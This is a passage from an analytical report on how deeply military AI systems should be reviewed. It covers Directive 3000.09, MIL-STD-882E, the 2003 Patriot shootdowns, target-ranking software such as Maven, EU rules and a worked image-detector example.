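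A target-ranking tool is the hardest to classify. It is nominally influential, since no strike happens unless someone acts on its list, and that category requires level 3. If several independent checks stand between the list and the strike, the tool fits the redundant category, which oddly requires more work, at level 2. If officers approve nearly everything on the list, the tool is in effect choosing the targets while a person has a chance to intervene, so an assessor could call it semi-autonomous and require level 1. The right category depends on what reviewers do under time pressure, which a programme office cannot know before it runs trials with them.

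It is also unclear whether striking a wrong target counts as a mishap, which the standard defines as an event that causes unintentional harm. A missile that hits the building it was aimed at has done what its operators intended, even if they were mistaken about who was inside. Safety engineers might leave such a strike to the intelligence staff, who may not know the standard. Kapusta and colleagues use a broader notion of harm that would settle the question, because it includes damage to the mission and to society.

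According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, engineers must assess hazards from AI and autonomy as part of the standard's process. But the tasks at each level suit conventional software best. Analysing a neural network's code shows how the program multiplies numbers, but very little about what it has learned. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), the services' guide to these tasks, is older than most of the AI systems the Pentagon now wants to field. A learned controller could pass the code analysis at level 1 without anyone having audited its training data. The method for choosing the level is still useful, because it doesn't depend on whether the software is learned. The YFQ-42A's autopilot would have been at level 1 whatever technique its engineers had used.

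### The directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the depth of review according to who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages its own targets once someone has activated it, even if an operator watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, point them out, rank them by priority and choose when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection.

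American rules require both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo realistic testing and to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review twice. Before formal development begins, the weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, it needs approval from the same panel, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review of the weapon.

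Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones in the same way.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

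The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms, or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Little is known about how the review works in practice. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it "incredibly rigorous". But in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that an official said in August 2023 that the process had started, and that officials would not discuss particular weapons. The review may have discouraged developers from proposing autonomous weapons during those first six years, or the exemptions may have covered everything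 they wanted to build, and public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

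Memorandum 11 ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and to review it every year. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, and the Pentagon's website still has the January 2023 version. One aim of the update, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The Pentagon could achieve that without extending the review to software that recommends targets.

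### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervised defences are exempt because a crew may not have time to approve each shot at a salvo of missiles. The Patriot air-defence system shows what can go wrong. It tracks and classifies incoming objects and, depending on its settings, either waits for the crew's approval to fire or fires by itself while they watch.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification equipment had a fault, so it did not answer the battery's signal. A British board of inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on recognising threats than on recognising false alarms.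 On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

The soldiers who shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so a person formally made the decision. But they had no good evidence independent of the computer. The one signal that could have contradicted the computer was missing, and the computer treated its absence as a further sign of an enemy.

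Coalition aircraft flew so often that even rare errors were likely. They flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and about 60 Patriot units were deployed. If each sortie came within view of ten units on average, the units had 410,000 opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Two fatal mistakes would then be a rate of about one in 200,000, far too low for a peacetime trial with a few hundred aircraft to detect. A much cheaper trial could have exposed the conditions behind the Tornado accident by flying one aircraft towards a battery with its identification equipment switched off.

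Under the current directive, a Patriot that defends a base against missiles would probably be exempt from the senior review in either mode. It would still need realistic tests and trained operators. The 2012 version named human error and failures of interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The exemption is defensible because a base under missile attack needs a fast response, but the two accidents are a strong reason to test exempt systems with their crews, including with false alarms.

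### Software that only recommends targets

The directive requires even less of a tool like Maven. If Maven counts as an information system, the directive does not apply to it. If it counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the testing rules apply but the senior review does not. By contrast, some of the Pentagon's most senior officials would twice review a small drone that could find and attack empty radar trucks by itself, even though it might never kill anyone.

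The Pentagon defends this line by arguing that a person makes the decision. An official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the people who operate an AI tool and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using it lawfully. The law of war still applies to every strike. Even when they rely on a ranked list, commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

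Maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence targeting, and a handful of top officials could not review every program that an intelligence officer opens. A senior review of the software would not necessarily have prevented the Minab strike either, because the wrong information was in a separate database.

The same official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS points out that this phrase does not appear in the department's policy. The protection comes from how commanders choose to use the software, and they could change that without changing the directive.

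The legal argument is also insufficient. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons too, yet the Pentagon still requires a senior review of them, so it evidently believes that legal duties alone do not show that a weapon works. A commander who must take feasible precautions needs to know how often a tool is wrong, which cannot be learned from the law.

The remaining claim, that a person decides, depends partly on whether people notice the tool's errors. The Patriot crew did not. The experiments with cadets and radiologists suggest that noticing errors depends on how easily people can check the advice and how long they have. In practice, a tool that recommends targets differs substantially from a weapon that selects them if reviewers catch 95 per cent of wrong targets, but much less if they catch 20 per cent.

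CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary gives this some support by defining a weapon system as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment, services and people needed to use them. But a kill chain changes constantly, so officials would have to decide which changes require a new review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping the directive's structure and tightening its terms, because people who use "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "agentic" interchangeably can overlook dangers when they deploy a system.

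A narrower change would close most of the gap. The directive could require a review of any software that nominates or ranks individual targets for lethal attack, which would exclude mapping and weather software. The reviewers would need trial evidence of how many wrong targets the staff catch at the planned pace, and the programme would need another review if that pace rose sharply. The reviewers could be less senior than those who approve autonomous weapons, as long as they did not work for the programme. The review would cause some delay, which the January 2026 strategy treats as the greater danger, but a tool already in use for years can stay in service during the trial.

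JSP 936 does not have this gap, since it covers decision support and singles out AI that helps to apply force. But it has a related weakness, because a team may assume that its reviewers work as intended. Under both countries' rules, an untested belief that human checking works can therefore reduce the depth of review.

### The European guideline and the AI Act

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a risk guideline from a working group, deals mainly with the type of evidence. For each risk, it lists the possible damage, the qualities to measure and the remedies. For example, if a system assigns high confidence to wrong predictions, the guideline recommends measuring its reliability, testing it in realistic conditions and having it give more information about its reasons. If staff lose skills because they rely on AI, it recommends training them both with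 and without AI.

The guideline has no severity scale or levels of approval. It would help an engineer choose tests for a target-ranking tool, but not decide whether ten tests or 10,000 were enough, or who should accept the remaining risk. It acknowledges that regulations are needed to define which safety risks are tolerable. EU defence ministries approved the group's main paper in December 2024, according to the page for the European Defence Agency's *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (2025).

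The EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to risk, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reasons given in its recitals are that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the better framework for military AI. The exclusion covers only these purposes, so if an army lends its image-recognition software to the police, the Act applies to the police's use. The depth of review for the army's own use depends on national rules.

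## What the cases share, where they differ and what assurance each needs

Official schemes set the depth of review mainly by how much harm a system could do and how much control it has. A risk profile also covers whether anyone would notice an error in time and how many decisions it would affect. The table compares the main cases on all five questions.

| Case | How an error becomes harm | Time to stop it | Who or what can catch it | Decisions that share a fault | How well tests match real conditions |
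|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's target lists | An officer approves a wrong target | Hours or days, less as the pace rises | Reviewers with evidence from outside the target database | Every target that rests on the same records | Well for records, poorly for the pressure of war |
| Chatbots on GenAI.mil | Someone acts on a wrong answer | Depends on the task | The user, if the error shows | Every tool built on the same model | Well for office work, poorly for rare errors |
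| Parts forecasts | A worn part stays in place, or sound parts use up the spares | Usually days or weeks | A scheduled inspection, unless the forecast has replaced it | Every aircraft that uses the forecast | Well in peacetime, poorly for a new war |
| X-62A and YFQ-42A | A wrong command causes a crash | Seconds | A safety pilot on the X-62A; nobody on board the YFQ-42A | Every aircraft with the same software | Well for flight, poorly for an enemy |
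| Drone boats | The boat hits something or capsizes its towboat | Seconds to a few minutes | Watchers or an operator with a stop control | Every boat with the same software | Well for open water, less well for busy harbours |
| RACER's vehicles | The vehicle hits a person or a ditch, or stops under fire | A few seconds | A safety operator in a following vehicle | Every vehicle with the same software | Well only on similar ground |
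| Task Force 59's alerts | A false or duplicated alert sends people after the wrong vessel | Minutes or hours | A watchstander who can see the original images | Alerts from every boat that runs the same model | Fairly well, with decoy boats |
| Patriot | The battery fires at a friendly aircraft | About a minute | A crew with evidence apart from the computer's | Every battery with the same software | Well for a chosen fault, poorly for rare ones |

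In each accident, people relied on a safeguard that did not work. Reviewers revalidated the school at Minab, two distracted people kept watch on the Patapsco River, and a single message released the safety lock in Channel Islands Harbor. Learned software was seldom the part that clearly failed. That is weak evidence that learned software is safe, because a wrong label in an analysis tool, unlike a crash, usually doesn't attract investigators.

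This difference in visibility affects how an armed force can learn from errors. When a boat hits a pier, it is damaged and somebody has to explain why, but a wrong label looks the same as a correct one. Suppose an analysis tool makes 1,000 errors a month and its users notice and log 50. The next version makes 1,500 errors, but they are more plausible, so users notice only 30. Logged errors would fall by 40 per cent even though actual errors had risen by 50 per cent.

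The cases also differ in what determines how long a person has to act. An operator's time to stop a vehicle depends on speed and distance, and no order from headquarters can change it during an emergency. An analyst's time to review each item depends on how many items arrive and how many colleagues share them, so a commander can lengthen it, or shorten it by raising the pace.

Logistics errors usually develop slowly, and people often discover them without checking for them, when a part breaks or a depot runs short. But if a forecast has replaced a safety inspection, discovering the error when the part breaks is too late.

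### Which evidence suits which use

For autonomous aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles, most of the evidence must exist before the mission starts. The reason, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), is that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. They need to set limits on where and how the system may move, show that a monitor can enforce those limits, and confirm in live trials that the whole arrangement works.

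The guidebook recommends certifying such systems task by task, much as people gain qualifications one at a time. An army could approve a RACER vehicle for daytime supply runs on dry ground, then for night driving, and withhold approval for carrying the wounded until it has better evidence. This approach suits platforms because tasks such as driving at night are easy to define and forbid. It takes more work because each task needs its own realistic scenarios and measures of success.

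Testers can also plot failures over time to see whether a system is improving and predict when it will be good enough. But according to the guidebook, most of the statistical models behind these curves do not account for changes in the environment.

The same guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. Testers of analysis tools can instead use the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, meaning trials of whether a system works in realistic use. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether those users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also requires a set of test data that developers never see, including unfamiliar and erroneous inputs.

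Those requirements would support trials with planted errors, but an analysis tool also needs audits of its records and random checks of both its output and what it discarded. The manual does not yet cover generative AI, including GenAI.mil's chatbots and the language model in Maven, whose errors may be especially hard for users to see.

For logistics, the best evidence is a comparison between forecasts and what happened. A squadron can run new software silently for some months while mechanics follow the old schedule. Nobody acts on the forecasts, so they can't distort the data, and engineers can count how many failures the software predicted and how many it missed. They can then set the threshold for a warning by weighing the consequences of a needless repair against those of a failure. A silent trial works less well for a vehicle, because a different steering decision would have taken it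 somewhere else, and nobody knows what would have happened there.

### How deep to go, and when to go deeper

The cases suggest that reviewers should initially set the depth of a review according to the worst plausible harm an uncaught error could cause. They should accept a shallower review only if it is justified by safeguards tested in realistic conditions. They should require a deeper one if a single fault would affect many decisions or stay hidden for a long time.

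Under this rule, a forecast for cabin lights needs only the squadron's own records. A forecast that adds gearbox inspections can rely on the scheduled inspection as a tested safeguard, so an engineer from outside the squadron could review it. Until trials show that staff catch wrong targets at the pace of a real campaign, Maven's target lists need independent reviewers, and a very senior officer needs to accept the risk. A drone boat needs nearly as much assurance because the people watching it have little time to react, but a tested stop control could reduce the evidence its builders need about its steering.

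The same software can need a deeper review without any change to its code:

- Its output feeds a graver decision, as when an alert that used to send a patrol becomes evidence for a strike.
- A safeguard disappears, as when a gearbox forecast replaces an inspection.
- The pace rises, so that reviewers have seconds for an item instead of minutes.
- The surroundings change, as when a drone fighter leaves an empty test range to fly beside a crewed jet.

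Such changes are easy to miss because version control does not record them. The Department of Defense's manual requires programme managers to define what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Its examples of changes that call for a new evaluation, such as new sensors and data feeds, mostly concern the system's inputs. Programmes should also keep a register of who receives the output and what they use it for, and require permission before another office connects to the output. Otherwise a targeting staff could start using a supply office's data without the supply office's knowledge.

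### One image detector in three uses

Suppose an army trains a model to mark trucks and people in images. A depot wants it to count the trucks in its parks each morning, to work out how much fuel to order. An engineering team wants it to warn an uncrewed supply vehicle when someone is in its path. A targeting staff wants it to find enemy trucks in drone video. On labelled test images, the model finds 95 per cent of trucks and people, and 5 per cent of its marks are wrong.

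These errors matter less for the depot than they may seem to, because it needs only a roughly correct total. If there are 400 trucks, the model misses 20 and marks 20 other objects as trucks, so it still counts 400, though the errors won't cancel exactly every day.

We can infer much less about the vehicle from the score. At ten pictures a second, the detector has five chances to see a person in half a second. It would miss all five times only about once in three million if its misses were independent, but a soldier lying in long grass may be hidden in all five pictures. The detector may also perform worse on the vehicle than in the laboratory. Dstl points out that a platform's computer may store numbers less precisely than the one used to train the model, so the trial has to use the vehicle's own computer.

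Even a perfect truck detector would not be enough for targeting. If one truck in 20 in the area is military, the detector would nominate 19 civilian trucks for each military one. Even if reviewers rejected 95 per cent of the civilian trucks and approved all the military ones, nearly half of the approved targets would be civilian.

The staff therefore has to narrow the search first, for example by nominating only trucks that drones have followed out of a confirmed military site. If 95 per cent of the nominated trucks are then military, reviewers have to catch about 81 per cent of the civilian ones to keep them below one in 100 approved targets. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted civilian trucks at wartime pace, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the true catch rate was above 83 per cent.

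The site records need an audit too, because if a "confirmed" barracks has become a bakery, the drones will follow delivery vans.

| | Counting trucks for supply | Warning a vehicle of people | Nominating targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The count is within 10 per cent of the true number on at least 19 days in 20 | The vehicle fails to stop for a person in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 | At the planned pace, fewer than one approved target in 100 is a civilian truck |
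| Evidence | Hand counts on 60 days, with every count by the detector inside the limit | About 3,000 encounters with standing, crouching and lying dummies, without a failure | Audits of site records and training labels, a trial with 100 planted civilian trucks, and checks on a sample of real nominations |
| Reviewer | A supply officer from another depot | A safety authority outside the programme | A team outside both the programme and the command; a senior officer accepts the remaining risk |
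| Withdrawal condition | Two weekly hand counts in one month show an error above 10 per cent | One failure to stop, in service or in a trial | Reviewers catch fewer than 81 per cent of planted trucks, the pace exceeds the trial's, or a strike hits a civilian truck |

The limits are illustrative. A senior officer would have to choose the real limit for targeting, and commanders would still have to judge whether each strike was lawful. But the amount of work is realistic. A clerk could do the depot's hand counts in less than a morning, while the vehicle's tests would take a month on a track that could run 100 encounters a day.

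The uses also need different detection thresholds. The vehicle's worst error is missing a person, so it should react even to doubtful detections, although too many false stops would make it useless or leave it exposed to fire. The targeting staff should set a high threshold for trucks but a low one for people, because overlooking a bystander can be as deadly as misidentifying a truck.

Some evidence, such as an audit of the labels or a test for planted backdoors, can serve all three offices. The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI models "in proportion to risk", with benchmarks for common uses that include object detection. But all three offices use object detection, so a benchmark for it cannot by itself determine how much more evidence each one needs. A test on pictures taken from a drone is also weak evidence of how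 well a model will detect objects from a camera two metres above the ground.

Each office should also decide separately when to accept a new version. If engineers retrain the model to count trucks better, it may get worse at spotting people who are lying down, and the depot's weekly hand count would not reveal that.

### Who can do the reviewing

These plans depend on each use having a competent reviewer. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, CETaS, January 2026) compares how British national security organisations, defence and the police check their AI. It draws on government guidance and 15 interviews with officials and people in industry.

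The national security organisations adopted AI early, when few companies sold assurance, so they built their own. GCHQ, for instance, developed a central repository called Bailo, in which each model's record goes through one technical review and one policy review. Defence has long experience of testing dangerous equipment, and interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" there, but they described its assurance of AI as immature. Defence is much larger and more fragmented than the national security organisations, and it lacks AI specialists and secure computers. Several interviewees called outside help critical. Police forces are mostly at an early stage, although they commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition.

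Interviewees from across these organisations wanted lighter checks for low-risk uses. But in some areas nobody had properly worked out the levels of risk, so people were unsure how much assurance a project needed. Fifteen interviews are not enough to show how common this confusion is.

Karner and colleagues also compare ways to organise testing. A shared laboratory can test models quickly, but it may become a bottleneck and miss faults that appear only when a model is part of a larger system. A competition between suppliers can identify the best model, but it is hard to use for testing AI built into a platform. Under a mixed approach, the government sets the criteria and thresholds, suppliers provide the evidence, and the government validates the result.

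The mixed approach fits the detector best. A laboratory could test the model once for all three offices, the supplier could run the tests with dummies on its own track, and the army could repeat a random sample of those tests. The trial with planted trucks has to involve the real targeting staff, so no supplier can do it alone.

### Labels that understate the risk

Teams that rate the risk of their own systems have a reason to rate it low if a low rating means less work. The best evidence comes from civilian government. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) examined 70 organisations that were using or had used 433 AI systems. The organisations rated most of their systems as minimal risk and said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. The auditors concluded that self-assessment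 creates an incentive to choose the lowest category, and called for outside oversight. The court's slides on the investigation (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024) quote an organisation that expected to "reclassify some systems" once it did the formal rating.

The auditors showed that the incentive exists but did not show how many ratings were wrong. Many of the low ratings were probably right, because about two-thirds of the systems served internal processes such as transcribing speech, but a military team has the same incentive.

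The objection is a good reason to take the rating away from the team that benefits from it, but not to abandon ratings. Every new use could start at the deepest level of assurance, and the team would need evidence to lower it. An outside group could also re-rate a random sample of systems each year. If it checked 100 low-rated systems and found none that deserved a higher rating, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of all low-rated systems were rated too low. The group should also review incidents, because a serious accident with a low-rated system suggests that the rating was wrong or that the system's use had changed.

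### One standard for everything

A single standard would remove the argument over ratings, give staff only one set of rules to learn, and let offices reuse each other's results. Karner and colleagues found that British organisations often did not know what their peers had already worked out, and a single standard could help fix that.

They also warn that common criteria for all types of AI may miss some risks and restrict harmless uses too much. This warning is based on one interview with someone from industry, but the detector example supports it. If the vehicle's standard applied to every use, the depot would have to spend a month driving at dummies before it could use the detector to count its trucks, while under the depot's standard the army could approve a targeting tool after 60 days of counting.

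The terms, documents and order of steps can be the same for everyone while the evidence differs. U.S. law already leans toward this approach. Congress has ordered a standard framework by 1 June 2027, which must include assessment levels that depend on "ultimate use case-based risk".

The same law requires an assessment only of "major" AI systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. But a system's number of users is a poor measure of how many people it puts at risk. A personnel chatbot with thousands of users could qualify, while a targeting tool with 60 users would not, however many people its errors might kill. Other rules may still require tests of the targeting tool.

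A House subcommittee proposed better criteria in May 2026. Its draft for the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons together with those on AI that develops or recommends targets. The policies would have to categorise systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequence. They would cover target-ranking software, which can fall outside the current weapons review. The Pentagon would also have to tell Congress twice a year which systems and uses it had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Those reports would help show whether the categories change any decisions.

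### When waiting costs lives

The most serious objection to deep assurance is that people may die while a useful system waits for approval. Dstl treats using a system too late as a failure, as well as using it before it is safe. One of the British interviewees complained that defence would get "one model a decade" if it bought models the way it buys tanks.

How much harm a delay does depends on the system. Suppose two wounded soldiers a month die while stretcher teams are carrying them to safety. A new evacuation robot has an 80 per cent chance of halving that number and a 20 per cent chance of having a fault that would double it. A one-month trial would show whether it has the fault. Waiting for the trial would lead to an average of 0.8 more deaths, because there is an 80 per cent chance that the robot would have saved one person that month. Skipping the trial would lead to an average of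 0.4 more deaths for each month a faulty robot stayed in use, because there is a 20 per cent chance of two extra deaths a month. The trial is therefore worth the wait if the army would otherwise take more than two months to notice the fault.

The case for fielding a system early is therefore strongest when its failures are obvious and someone can withdraw it quickly. Even with the robot, the difference between two deaths and four in a single month is hard to tell from chance. The case is weakest for analysis tools, because an error like the one in the Minab record can go uncorrected for years. A targeting tool fielded a month early may save lives in that month, but nobody may find a hidden fault in it until after a strike.

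An army can also reduce the harm caused by waiting if it approves the safer tasks first. The House draft would allow conditional or temporary use with measures to limit the risk, and Karner and colleagues note that the acceptable risk may differ when a war breaks out. During the trial month, the robot could carry water and ammunition, which would keep some soldiers off dangerous roads and show how often it gets stuck. These trips would not show whether a wounded passenger would survive the ride, so the army would still need the trial before using the robot for evacuations.
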